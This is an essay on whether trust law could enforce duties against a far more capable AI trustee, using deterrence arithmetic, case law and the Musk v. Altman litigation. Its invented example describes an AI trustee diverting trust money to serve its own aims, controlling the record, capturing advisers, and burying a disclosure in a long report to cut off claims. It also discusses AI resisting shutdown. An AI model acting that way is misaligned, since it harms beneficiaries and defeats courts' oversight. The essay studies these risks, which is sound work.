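# Enforcing a trust when the trustee is far more capable than its beneficiaries and the courts

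## How a trust is enforced, and what changes when the trustee is far more capable

A trust is a legal arrangement in which a trustee controls property but must use it for the beneficiaries or, in a charitable trust, for a stated purpose. The person who creates the trust, the settlor, transfers the property to the trustee and sets the terms, usually in a document called the trust instrument. The trustee becomes the legal owner and can sell shares, sign leases and move money.

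Settlors split control from benefit mostly because the beneficiaries cannot or should not manage the property themselves. They may be children, ill, bad with money, or not yet born. Some settlors want an expert in charge, or want a gift to pay out over decades after their death. The drawback is that the trustee has the powers of an owner but lacks an owner's reasons to take care of the property.

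Trust law began as an answer to that problem. In medieval England, donors transferred land to a local person to hold for Franciscan friars, whose order forbade them to own property. The common law courts recognised only the legal owner, so beneficiaries had no remedy there if the holder kept the profits. They petitioned the Lord Chancellor instead, and the modern trust grew out of the Chancellors' practice of making holders keep their promises. Enforcement still depends on beneficiaries and judges who can find out what a trustee has done, understand it and put it right. Nobody knows whether they could do so against an AI trustee far more capable than any of them, because no such trustee exists. But the methods of enforcement are old and well documented, so it is possible to consider how well each would work against one.

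### What a trustee owes

The details of trust law vary by jurisdiction. The *Uniform Trust Code* (2000), from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, is a convenient statement of the law for the United States. It is a model statute for the states to enact, with official comments by its drafters. Most of its rules are defaults that a settlor can change in the trust instrument, but a settlor cannot excuse the trustee from acting in good faith.

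A trustee's first duty is loyalty, which means it must run the trust solely in the interests of the beneficiaries. Under the "no further inquiry" rule, if the trustee buys trust property for itself, a beneficiary can generally have the sale undone, even if the trustee acted in good faith and paid a fair price. A milder rule covers deals with a company in which the trustee has an interest that might sway its judgment. Courts presume a conflict, but the trustee can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that an independent party would have got similar terms. English courts have long been just as strict. Brown (2025), in *AI and trusteeship*, recounts the 1726 case of *Keech v Sandford*, in which a landlord refused to renew a lease for a child beneficiary and the trustee took the lease for himself. The court made him hand over the profits, even though the child could not have had the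 lease.

Prudence means reasonable care, skill and caution, judged against the purposes and circumstances of the particular trust. The commissioners wrote that "a trustee is not an insurer." The standard applies to the trustee's conduct, so a trustee that invests sensibly and loses money has committed no breach and owes nothing for the loss.

The duty to account covers records and reports. Under the Code, the trustee must keep trust property apart from its own and report at least once a year to the people who receive or might receive payments. The report must list what the trustee holds, received and spent, and what it paid itself. Where feasible, the trust's ownership must also appear in the records of an outsider such as a bank or broker, because of the risk of mistake or theft. English trustees, however, need not disclose their reasons for a decision, so a beneficiary may learn exactly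 what a trustee paid without learning why. Brown traces this rule to nineteenth- and twentieth-century cases.

### From complaint to recovery

Under the Code, a court supervises a trust continuously only if it has specifically ordered that. It can act on its own initiative and appoint someone to investigate the facts, but it normally intervenes only when an interested person asks it to. Enforcement therefore begins with someone who has standing, the legal right to bring a claim. Beneficiaries and co-trustees have standing, though a child needs an adult to use it.

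The trustee must also tell beneficiaries the material facts they need to protect their interests, and must answer their requests for information promptly unless that would be unreasonable. The commissioners regard a serious failure to keep beneficiaries informed as an especially good reason to remove a trustee, because the trustee may be hiding something worse.

Once a case is before it, the court can order a formal accounting, forbid a planned transaction, suspend the trustee, or put a temporary replacement in charge of the property. A judge will say what a trustee's powers and duties are, but will not ordinarily tell the trustee how to use its discretion. A serious breach is enough to remove a trustee, and several small breaches together may be, as may a persistent failure to run the trust effectively. A single minor breach usually is not. A trustee who commits a breach must pay either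 the sum that would put the trust where it would have been without the breach or the profit the trustee made from it, whichever is greater.

Each step in enforcement depends on the ones before it. A beneficiary who never hears of a payment will not sue over it, and a judge with poor evidence cannot find a serious breach. A trustee that wanted to escape enforcement would therefore need to defeat only one early step.

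### The gap that trust law already tolerates

Knowing more than the beneficiaries does not disqualify a trustee. Settlors appoint banks and lawyers for their expertise, and some beneficiaries are infants. The law holds more skilled trustees to a higher standard. Under the Code, a trustee with special expertise must use it. In England, as Brown notes, a judge ruled in *Bartlett v Barclays Bank* (1980) that an expert trustee must meet a higher standard than an ordinary prudent businessperson.

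A higher standard is useful only if someone can tell whether the trustee met it, and with human trustees someone usually can. Beneficiaries know much less than a bank that serves as their trustee, but if they distrust it, they can hire an accountant, or an investment manager from a rival bank, who understands the business as well as the trustee does. Some rules also reduce how much the court has to understand. Under the no-further-inquiry rule, for example, a judge can set aside a trustee's purchase of trust property without deciding whether the price was fair.

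Whether the law can still enforce a trust depends on the size and kind of the gap in ability. A trustee that was brilliant at picking shares and ordinary at everything else would probably cause little trouble, since an auditor could still see where the money went. Enforcement would be harder if the trustee was better than every expert the beneficiaries could hire to check it, including at explaining its own conduct.

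### Can an AI be a trustee today?

As of late 2026, AI is a tool that trustees use. Mondaq's *The Future Of Fiduciary Services Isn't Fully Automated* describes professional firms using it to check clients' identities, draft agreements and prepare accounts, and recommends mandatory human approval. In UK pensions, where trustees look after other people's retirement savings, AI use is universal, according to an industry survey cited in Sibthorpe's *AI in pensions* (2026). The Pensions Regulator set out its first expectations in May, in *TPR clarifies expectations for responsible use of AI in workplace pensions* (2026). According to a summary by the trade publication IPE, AI should support human decisions, and trustees cannot pass responsibility to a technology provider. In November, a working group that the regulator convened published a practical guide, as reported in Professional Pensions'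 *TPR-convened working group sets out practical guide to AI for trustees* (2026).

Lawyers disagree about whether an AI could itself be a trustee. Brown, who teaches trusts law at Swansea University, argues that it could not, for two reasons. First, an AI has no legal personality, so it cannot owe duties or be held responsible for breaking them. He reads even the English statute that lets trustees delegate to agents as assuming that those agents are legal persons. Second, trusteeship calls for human conscience and judgment. He cites a case in which a beneficiary entitled to 46/80ths of the shares in a hotel company asked for the shares themselves. The court refused because a controlling stake is worth more than its proportionate share of the total value, so the other beneficiaries would have lost out. Brown thinks current AI cannot make such decisions.

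The first ground describes the law accurately, though a legislature could change it. The second mixes two claims. One is that software cannot work out that control of a company carries a premium. This is a weak claim about ability, since the premium is an ordinary question of valuation, and it would certainly not apply to a superhuman system. The other is that a trustee ought to have a human conscience, an objection that improving the software would not resolve.

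On the other side, Reyes (2024), in *Trust Law and AI*, argues that an AI should be able to serve as an acceptable trustee of an express trust, meaning one that a settlor sets up deliberately, and that discretionary decisions are no bar. He considers the practical difficulties soluble. One of his suggestions, by Brown's account, is to have human protectors assist the AI. (A protector is a person whom the trust instrument gives powers over the trustee, such as a veto or the power to dismiss it.)

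American law may be looser about delegation. Palkowski (2026), in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, points out that the statute governing trust investment in most states does not define "agent", and that courts ask how carefully the trustee chose, limited and monitored its agent. He concludes that a trustee can probably delegate investing to an AI while remaining responsible itself. But the same body of law makes the agent owe the trust a duty of reasonable care, and under the Code an agent that accepts the work submits to the jurisdiction of the local courts. Palkowski does not resolve the difficulty that software can neither owe such a duty nor submit to a court's jurisdiction.

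Murphy (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, describes a "settlor-trained" AI trustee, an idea he developed with his law partner David Hirsch. The settlor would train a model on emails, journals and answers to hypothetical questions so that it could decide as the settlor would have. Murphy accepts that current law seems to prevent an AI from being the trustee, so he would appoint a limited liability company whose rules require its human manager to follow the AI's directions. The company is a legal person, so it can be sued. But Murphy also presents the manager as the safeguard against the AI's errors, and it is hard to see how the manager could prevent those errors while having to follow the AI's directions.

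An AI could thus control a trust well before any court would call it a trustee. In *The Fiduciary Vacuum*, Erskine (2026) describes a hypothetical trust that he considers already lawful in several American states. Its terms give investment decisions to an outside "trust director" who owes the beneficiaries no duty of loyalty, protect the trustee from liability for following the director, and keep the trust's existence secret from the beneficiaries. The director then lets an AI reallocate the assets, and nobody is answerable if the AI does harm.

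### A superhuman trustee, and an invented example

A superhuman trustee here means an AI trustee that is much better than any human enforcer at investing, reasoning, arguing and predicting people. An enforcer is anyone who can hold the trustee to its duties: a beneficiary, a co-trustee, a protector, an attorney general (the public official who enforces charitable trusts) or a court. The definition of a superhuman trustee covers only ability, so such a trustee might be perfectly loyal.

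In this invented example, the law allows AI trustees, and a superhuman AI manages a $100 million trust for two siblings, aged 12 and 15. The AI invests the fund, keeps the ledger and decides what to pay the children. It overpays an outside supplier for computing by $5 million a year because the supplier's growth serves the AI's own aims. By the time the younger child turns 18, the overpayments will total $30 million, not counting the returns the money would have earned.

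Enforcement could fail here in four ways, and they can overlap.

The trustee may know important facts that the enforcers do not. The AI knows what the computing is worth and why it chose this supplier, while the siblings may not know that there is a supplier.

The trustee also controls the record, since it produces or keeps the evidence by which others will judge it. Even if the siblings had the whole ledger, and every entry matched a real invoice and a real payment, the ledger would still contain only what the AI chose to write down about its reasons.

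A more capable trustee also has an advantage in interpreting the trust instrument. Trust instruments use words like "reasonable" and "benefit", and a trustee that argues better than its opponents and the judge can find a reading that permits what it has done and defend it. For example, it might argue, sometimes correctly, that a prudent trustee pays extra for a dependable supplier.

The last is capture, in which appointment, money, dependence or persuasion leads an enforcer to serve the trustee's interests. An adviser who speaks for the children might rely on the AI for every figure and explanation, and so adopt its view of the trust without being bribed.

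The example involves a disloyal trustee, but the same $5 million could leave the fund for other reasons. A loyal AI might misjudge the market and believe the price was fair. Or it might interpret its duties differently from the family, and think the settlor's wish for a lasting fund justified paying a premium for secure supply. Honest disagreements like this also happen with human trustees. Murphy cites the case of Beryl Buck, who left a fortune to help the needy in one California county. The fortune grew enormously after her death, the trustees wanted to spend some of it elsewhere, and a court had to decide what she would have wanted. Beneficiaries cannot settle such a dispute by stating what they want, because under the Code their "interests" are those given by the terms of the trust.

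The ledger might look the same in all three cases, but the law treats them differently. If the trustee was disloyal, a court can undo the transaction and make the trustee give up any profit. A trustee that made a mistake is liable only if it was careless. A trustee that is unsure what the trust's terms mean can ask a court for instructions before it acts, and the Code protects one that reasonably relies on the written terms. An honest trustee that has made a mistake needs someone to find it, and one that misreads the terms needs a ruling. The threat of punishment mainly affects a trustee that is considering a breach and can estimate the odds of being held liable.

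## Estimating whether enforcement deters a breach

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968, shows how a calculating trustee of this kind would reason. It treats lawbreaking as an ordinary choice in which people commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from any other use of their time and money. Becker thought offenders had much the same motives as everyone else but faced different costs and benefits. He meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery, and it applies equally to a breach of trust.

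Let G be what the trustee gains from a breach, S the total sanction if someone holds it to account, and p the chance of that happening. The sanction includes everything the trustee would lose: the repayment, any penalty, and whatever staying in office was worth to it. With probability p the trustee ends up with G − S, and otherwise it keeps G. In these letters, Becker's formula for the expected value of the offence is

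p × U(G − S) + (1 − p) × U(G)

where U is the value the offender puts on each outcome. An offender who is neutral about risk cares only about the average, which is G − pS. So the law deters a self-interested, risk-neutral trustee only if

p × S ≥ G.

A somewhat smaller sanction would deter a trustee that dislikes risk, and deterring one that likes risk would take a larger sanction. Nobody knows how an AI trustee would view risk, so the calculations here assume it is risk-neutral.

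An order merely to repay sets S equal to G, so it fails this test whenever p is below one, because the expected cost, pG, is then less than G. Kelly (2022), in *On Disgorgement and Punitive Damages in Trust Law*, gives the example of a trustee who gains $80 from a breach that costs the beneficiary $100. If the beneficiary recovers the loss one time in four, the breach costs the trustee $25 on average, leaving him an expected profit of $55. To deter him, the court would have to multiply the award by 1/p and order $400. Taking the trustee's profit instead of compensating the loss has the same problem. In Kelly's second example, the trustee gains $120 and has a 20% chance of having to give it up, so the court would need to take $600.

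By this standard the usual remedy under the Uniform Trust Code is too weak, because it multiplies neither the loss nor the profit. American courts seldom awarded punitive damages against trustees before the mid-1970s, but courts in many states now do, typically for an "egregious" breach. Kelly thinks that is the wrong test, because a brazen theft that everyone can see needs no multiplier, and a routine breach needs one if it is hard to detect.

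The value of p for human trustees is unknown. Kelly reports there are no reliable data on how often trustees escape liability. He cites a 1993 study of fraud by companies that suggests a detection rate of about 30%. He suspects the rate is lower for trustees, partly because a beneficiary unhappy with a trustee cannot sell out as a shareholder can.

### The chance of getting through five steps

In the invented example, the AI overpays its supplier by $5 million a year. Suppose the supplier's growth is worth the full $5 million to the AI, so G is $5 million for one year's breach. For enforcement to succeed, someone has to notice the payment and sue, then obtain the relevant information. The record has to prove the breach, the court has to decide correctly, and someone has to carry out its order. The probabilities below are also invented. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier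 steps have succeeded, so multiplying them gives p.

| Step | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices and sues | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| They obtain the information | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The record proves the breach | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| The court decides correctly | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Someone carries out the order | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Chance of being held to account** | **about 0.33** | **0.084** |
| **Sanction needed to deter a $5 million gain** | **about $15 million** | **about $60 million** |

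In the easier case, each step works four times out of five, but the trustee still escapes about two times out of three. An order to repay the $5 million would cost it $1.6 million on average. In the harder case, the same order would cost it $420,000 on average and leave it almost $4.6 million ahead.

The sanction also has to come from outside the trust. If the court took $60 million out of the siblings' $100 million fund, they would be paying themselves. A trustee cannot lose more than it has, so p must reach some minimum to deter a given breach. If the AI or its owner had posted a $20 million bond and had nothing else to lose, the chance of being held to account would have to be at least 0.25 to deter a $5 million breach.

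Becker saw that a severe punishment can make up for a low chance of being punished. For risk-neutral offenders, the cheapest policy is to catch almost nobody and punish those few enormously. With trustees, this policy is limited by how much they can pay and by the risk of punishing honest ones. Suppose a court would wrongly hold an honest trustee liable 3% of the time. Behaving well then has an expected cost too, so deterrence depends on how much more likely a dishonest trustee is to be held liable than an honest one. The sanction needed in the harder case rises from about $60 million to about $93 million, and few careful people would accept the job on those terms. Kelly cites a similar objection from the legal scholar Samuel Bray, who argues that punitive damages mostly frighten cautious trustees, who need it least, and do little to stop reckless ones.

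A single advantage can lower every probability in the table, even though the table lists them separately. Human trustees tend to have uneven skills, so one who is good at charming people may still keep poor records. A superhuman trustee could use its skill at predicting people at every step. It could choose a payment that nobody will query, answer a request for information in a way that satisfies whoever asked, keep records that suit its later defence, and guess which argument will appeal to the judge. If such a trustee cut each 0.8 in the easier case to 0.6, the overall chance would fall from 0.33 to about 0.08.

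For the same reason, improving a single step has a limited effect. If the siblings had a professional watching the fund and the chance that someone noticed and sued rose from 0.5 to 0.9, p in the harder case would rise only to about 0.15, and the sanction would still have to be about $33 million. Even if that step were certain, p would be only 0.17. Adding 0.1 to the probability of every step instead would raise p slightly more, to 0.18. Help at every step, such as from an independent AI that can both read the ledger and argue in court, could therefore be worth more than perfecting any one step.

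A single value of p is still a simplification, because the AI has to get away with the overpayment every year, which helps the enforcers. If the AI had an independent 8.4% chance of being held to account in each of the six years until the younger child turns 18, the chance that it would be held to account at least once would be about 41%. The years are unlikely to be independent, though, since a cover story that worked in the first year will probably work in the second.

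A trustee is harder to deter if it can choose breaches that are unlikely to lead to liability. Suppose half of the breaches open to it carried a 60% chance of liability and half a 5% chance. The average would be about the same as in the easier case, but a trustee that could tell the two kinds apart would commit only the safer ones. Deterring a safer breach that would gain it $5 million would take a sanction of $100 million.

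### Is a more capable agent a worse risk?

The analysis so far assumes that greater ability lowers p. Economists have a large literature on agents, meaning people hired to act for someone else (the "principal"), but it supports this assumption less than one might expect. The economist Robin Hanson made this point in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), a reply to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who feared that humans would gradually lose their influence over the future to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals.

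Agents can earn more than their ordinary pay when the principal cannot see everything they know and do. Economists call the extra "agency rent". Hanson finds it plausible that rents grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so that a principal who gets twice as much also loses twice as much. He argues that Christiano is right only if rents and losses grow so fast that better agents leave the principal worse off, and he knows of no support for that in the literature. Economists typically model agents as reasoning perfectly in every situation, which makes them in effect infinitely smart, and the losses in these models are still modest. Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs help managing a fortune or a kingdom. He doubts that the child would do worse by hiring more capable people, and suspects the child would do better.

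Hanson asks whether the child ends up better off, not whether the agent kept to its duties. Suppose the AI earns $12 million a year on the siblings' fund, where a human trustee would have earned $6 million, and diverts $5 million of it. The children are $1 million ahead, but the trustee is still in breach. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) partly supports Hanson, because it finds that a somewhat misaligned but highly capable agent can be worth using if its abilities open up better opportunities. It also finds that a capable agent may get into worse situations than the principal would have met alone. Hiring the AI could therefore be a good bargain even if nobody could enforce the trust against it.

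Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied with examples of real child rulers. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector, the future Richard III, took his throne and probably had him killed. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the chief administrator deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists study settings where strong institutions punish gross betrayal. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on institutions or rivals being able to keep AIs in check, and Armstrong did not think anyone could count on that.

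The examples are weaker evidence than they look, because advisers also overthrew many adult kings and we would need to know whether children lost their thrones more often. But Armstrong's point about institutions does not depend on the examples, and it matters a great deal for trusts. If an economist assumes in a model that courts will enforce the contract, the model's results cannot be evidence that courts could enforce a trust against a superhuman trustee.

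At least one economic model treats able agents as more dangerous. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models a ruler choosing a minister. A competent vizier is better at telling potential plotters apart, which makes him a riskier subordinate, so weak rulers in particular hire mediocre but loyal ones. Threats don't solve the problem, because the ruler can punish a betrayal only if he survives it. The mechanism partly applies to trusts, although a court's position is much safer than a dictator's. Like the vizier, a capable trustee can tell which betrayals are likely to succeed, and enforcers can punish a breach only if they still have the power to do so afterward.

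Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the literature behind Hanson's argument and concluded that it offers little evidence either way. They searched extensively and asked several specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They also found that a small change in a model's assumptions can change its result, so findings about one kind of agent may not transfer to another.

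Their most important criticism is that, in the vast majority of models, the principal knows every action open to the agent and is unsure only which one the agent took. The agent may be perfectly rational, but it chooses from a short list the economist wrote, such as working hard or slacking. An AI's extra ability might lie mainly in finding options nobody had listed. The siblings' adviser may know to look for theft or excessive fees but never think of an overpriced computing contract that promotes the AI's own aims. Carlier and Davidson doubted that modelling such blind spots would teach anyone much, because the modeller would have to decide in advance what the principal had overlooked.

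They were less worried than Armstrong about whether contracts could be enforced. They thought enforcement was plausible while AIs are about as capable as humans, or if other powerful AIs do the enforcing. They also expected people to stop using AIs whose contracts they could not enforce. That expectation is doubtful for a trust, because beneficiaries would have to notice that enforcement had failed, which is the first step in the table, and children cannot simply take their money elsewhere.

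The assumption that the agent has rivals could be the most useful of the three. Carlier and Davidson noted that AI systems are easy to copy, so competition might limit how much any one of them could take, although harder monitoring and more complex tasks would increase it. Hanson himself says that agency problems get harder when relevant information is hidden from other agents as well as from the principal, when an agent has few substitutes, and when agents can easily coordinate. An AI trustee would closely resemble the agents in the models if it had several equally capable and independent rivals, but not if it had no equals or if its only rivals were copies of itself that cooperated with it.

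Observing an AI's internal states might reduce what it can hide, but *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that a principal still might not be able to reliably infer its intent from them, and that the cost of monitoring would preserve the information gap anyway.

Hanson replied that he had claimed only that those who think AI is a special case bear the burden of argument. He added that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, and that economists would have had good reason to model this if it caused many of the failures seen in practice. This is a fair reply to the general complaint that economic models make assumptions. But a trustee that no hired expert can match is a special case in a way that matters. The literature does not show that such a trustee would be uncontrollable, and it gives little reason to assume that p would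 stay at the level of the easier case.

### Would a sanction work on an AI?

The condition p × S ≥ G also requires a sanction that the trustee cares about. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), Noam Kolt doubts that sanctions will work on AI agents as they do on people. He lists sanctions that a court or regulator might try: disabling an agent, cancelling its registration, banning it from certain activities, confiscating its assets, or altering or destroying it. He gives three reasons why these may fail. Developers and users may not want to build in sanctions that could cost them business. It may be impossible in practice to disable or destroy an agent more capable than humans. And even a sanction that someone could impose might not deter the agent, because its motives may be very unlike those of a person or a company.

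The doubt about developers is weaker for trustees than for AI agents in general. Anyone can deploy an ordinary software agent, but a settlor or a court must appoint a trustee, and if Brown is right, a legislature would have to change the law before any AI could take office. The same statute could require a bond and a working procedure for removal, and a developer that refused would lose the business. The doubt is just as strong where an AI controls a trust without being its trustee, as in Murphy's company or Erskine's hypothetical trust, because no one would check the AI's fitness for office.

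Whether anyone could impose the sanction depends largely on who holds the property. A court can stop an AI from running a trust without switching it off. If a bank holds the siblings' shares, the court can order the bank to take instructions from someone else, though the siblings would also lose any extra money the AI had been earning them compared with a human trustee. If the AI alone controls the passwords and keys that move the money, Kolt's doubt fully applies. Fines pose another problem because an AI may own nothing. Its owner or an insurer could pay, but the fine would then threaten the owner, who may be no better than the court at seeing what the AI is doing.

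The most serious doubt about deterrence is whether an AI trustee would care about the penalty. In *Governing AI Agents* (2026), Kolt quotes the legal scholar Robert Sitkoff, who describes the core of fiduciary duty, which includes a trustee's duty of loyalty, as deterrence by the threat of later liability. Kolt also quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's remark that "robots don't necessarily care about money." If that is true of an AI trustee, a $60 million fine may not deter it at all. Kolt adds that harm from AI agents often comes from a lack of competence, which a penalty would not fix. A more capable trustee should make fewer such mistakes, so a larger share of the remaining risk would come from its motives.

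In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Yonathan Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI agent that pursues goals will respond to liability or the seizure of its assets, provided that the penalty affects those goals and the agent learns of it. The agent does not need to value money for its own sake or respect the law. They built an online simulation in which readers can change the legal payoffs and watch language models adjust their behaviour. The simulation is evidence that present models respond to incentives they are shown, but it doesn't show how a far more capable system would weigh a sanction it thought it could avoid.

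In the invented trust, the AI's goal is for its supplier to grow. Removing the AI would stop the payments, and ordering the supplier to return the money would reverse the growth, so by this argument both might deter a breach. A fine might do so only if it used up resources the AI needed. The gain and the sanction also have to be measured by the AI's goals, which an outsider may not know. If the supplier's growth was worth far more to the AI than the $5 million it diverted, every sanction in the table is too small.

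Designing an AI to care more about penalties could make matters worse. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that an AI programmed to care about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. One that valued its own freedom might resist being shut down. Kolt would prefer agents that treat the law as binding even when no one enforces it, though he does not know whether anyone can build them. An AI that responds to sanctions will respond to p as well as S, and a superhuman trustee might find it easier to lower p, the chance of being held to account, than to give up the breach.

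## Finding someone who can sue, in time

A trustee can escape liability if nobody with standing sues, or if whoever does sue is too late.

*Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804) established in English law that a trust needs someone who could sue to enforce it, a rule lawyers call the beneficiary principle. A woman had left property to a bishop to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. Those words covered more than charity, so the attorney general could not enforce the gift as a charitable trust, and no particular person had a right to any of it. The court held the trust void because a court must be able to order performance in somebody's favour. If nobody could hold the bishop to the terms, he would in effect own the property.

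The rule has exceptions. English law allows a few trusts for monuments and animals, which Wilde's *Trusts of imperfect obligation* describes as real obligations with no one to enforce them. American law goes further. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a settlor can create a trust for a pet or another noncharitable purpose, and the trust instrument or the court can appoint someone to enforce it.

Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, argues that the beneficiary principle was always an enforcement device that ensured someone with a legal claim could monitor the trustee. She sees the spread of purpose trusts, including trusts for pets and frozen human remains, as a response to real limits of that principle. But she thinks that putting the settlor's wishes ahead of protecting beneficiaries displaces the people who hold rights and leaves trustees with more discretion. She would impose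 stricter duties on the trustees of purpose trusts, increase oversight, and limit how long the trusts last and how much they hold.

If Crawford is right about the principle's purpose, the principle is too weak for a superhuman trustee, because it requires only that a potential claimant exist. The siblings' trust in the invented example easily meets that requirement because it has two named beneficiaries, even though neither knows about the overpayments.

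### Who can sue

Hudson and Mitchell (2026) point out in *Standing in trusts law, the beneficiary principle* that people with standing decide how the law is enforced. Those people can also leave it unenforced, and each kind of enforcer has reasons to do so.

Beneficiaries have the most to gain from a lawsuit, but whoever sues shares the gains with the others. Suppose one of two siblings spends $2 million on a case that returns $5 million to the fund. Her half of the recovery is $2.5 million, so she nets only $500,000 unless the court makes someone else pay her costs. If the AI is also earning the fund twice what a human trustee would, she has little reason to look for a breach.

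Under the Code, a parent can usually act for children and people not yet born if the parent has no conflict of interest and no court has appointed a guardian. A court can also appoint a representative. The parent or representative may lose nothing personally if a claim lapses, and the beneficiaries they act for may not find out about the loss until they grow up.

A co-trustee can see how the trust is run and must take reasonable care to stop a serious breach by another trustee. But a co-trustee who has approved the computing bill for three years may be liable for not questioning it, so reporting the breach would mean admitting that failure. A protector with the power to dismiss the trustee could act without going to court, which would avoid several steps in enforcement, but would need a reason to do so.

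The attorney general has no general role in a private trust like the siblings'. If the $100 million were for scholarships instead, the attorney general might be the only person able to sue. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016), the first systematic survey of the state offices that oversee charities, counted about 355 lawyers and other staff in 48 US jurisdictions. Of those jurisdictions, 31% had less than one full-time post for charities, and only 19% had ten or more. Among the offices, 62% named fundraising abuses as a common area of enforcement and 36% named trusts.

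Those figures date from 2013 and 2014. *Charitable Oversight* (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025), written by state and federal charity officials, reports that resources for oversight had stayed largely static while the number of charities grew. More than 300,000 new organisations gained tax-exempt status from 2020 through 2023, which would be over 800 for each of the 355 staff in the earlier survey. Officials have an interest in saying their offices need more money, but the growth in charities is not in doubt. A superhuman trustee that filed its paperwork on time and attracted no complaints might never have to outwit such an office, because the office would spend its time on other cases.

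### A donor who sued too late

The lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* shows how long a dispute over a trust can last without a decision on whether there was a breach. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI and two of his co-founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, claiming that they had breached a charitable trust by turning OpenAI into a for-profit business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring in 2025 but did not sue.

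OpenAI argued that a donor could not enforce such a trust. It also argued that Musk had given up any interest by donating through intermediaries, mainly funds whose managers legally own the money once a donor pays it in. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in January 2026 in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (published by FindLaw). She held that Musk had standing as the settlor and also because he had a special interest in the trust's purpose. Denying standing to people who give through intermediaries, she wrote, would leave many charitable trusts harder to enforce. She left for trial whether Musk had given the money on the terms that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and keep its technology open, as he claimed. Without such terms, there might be no trust to enforce.

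In 2026, a jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. The nine jurors heard three weeks of testimony and reached their finding in less than two hours, the Daily Journal reported in *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was advisory, so the judge had to make the decision, and she agreed with the jurors.

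A limitation period is a deadline for suing. Some run from the date of the wrong, and others from when the claimant discovered it or should have. Musk had three years for the charitable trust claim, which put the cut-off at August 2021, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. He said the breach was not complete, or he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the limits on investors' profits. OpenAI replied that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that its for-profit arm dated from 2019.

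The January ruling describes what Musk knew before the cut-off. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk replied to neither. Altman told him that investors understood they "should never expect a profit." The judge saw no evidence that Altman gave Musk the details of the profit cap, which was above $250 billion, or told him that OpenAI had moved substantially all its assets out of the nonprofit. In September 2020, however, Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. A defence lawyer cited Musk's public complaints from that year when explaining the time-limit defence to The American Lawyer (2026).

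The jury did not say which event started the time limit for suing, so the verdict supports two different accounts. Musk may have had partial warnings and lost his claim before he understood the scale of the change. Or he may have understood it and saved the claim for use against a competitor, as OpenAI's lead lawyer said. On the first account, the case is a worrying precedent for beneficiaries, because few will be as well placed as Musk, who had been OpenAI's co-chair, had an employee on its board, and could afford any lawyer he wanted. The law professors Andhov and Murray, in *Elon Musk lost his case against OpenAI*, see the result as a sign of how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules for nonprofits.

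Musk said he would appeal. Other claims in the case are still pending, so he asked the judge for a separate final judgment that he could appeal at once. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, available by October, reported that the judge had not entered one and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still mentioned only his intention to appeal. An appeal would be difficult because the dispute over timing was factual and the judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

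### Giving just enough notice

Under the Uniform Trust Code, a trustee can shorten the time a beneficiary has to sue to one year by sending the beneficiary a report that adequately discloses a potential claim and states the time allowed for suing. Disclosure is adequate if a beneficiary who read the report would know of the claim or should have asked questions. Sending the report to a child's representative has the same effect as sending it to the child.

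Without an adequate report, the beneficiary can sue until five years after the trustee leaves office, the beneficiary's interest ends or the trust ends, whichever comes first. Human trustees retire or die, but an AI might serve for as long as the trust lasts, so those five years might not begin for decades. The AI would therefore have an unusually strong reason to send reports that start the one-year period for suing.

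Suppose that every year the AI sends the siblings' mother a 300-page report with the required notice about time limits. The report names the computing supplier and gives the price. On page 212 it adds that cheaper suppliers exist but that the trustee values reliability. All of this is true. The mother reads only the summary, sees that the fund has grown and puts the report away.

If the younger child uncovers the overpayments at 18, a judge could later decide that page 212 should have prompted a question. The family could then sue only over the payments in the latest report, which come to $5 million of the $30 million. This weakens the main advantage enforcers have against a repeated breach, because success in the sixth year would recover only a sixth of the money.

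The trustee would be writing for both a judge and this particular mother. The judge would read the report years later, knowing exactly which page to look at, and ask what a reasonable person should have noticed. The AI has had years to learn the mother's habits. A trustee that is very good at predicting people could satisfy the judge without alerting her. A human trustee can also bury a fact in a long report, but has to guess whether the reader will notice it.

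Many American states also protect children by pausing limitation periods until they reach adulthood, although a report to a child's representative may still start the limitation period under the Code. Whether fraud extends the Code's deadlines depends on other state law. English law sets no time limit for claims over a trustee's fraudulent breach, but the claimant must prove dishonesty, and the AI would point to page 212 as evidence of its candour. Some trusts send beneficiaries no reports because their terms keep the trusts secret from them. *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries* (Crawford, 2026) notes this trend.

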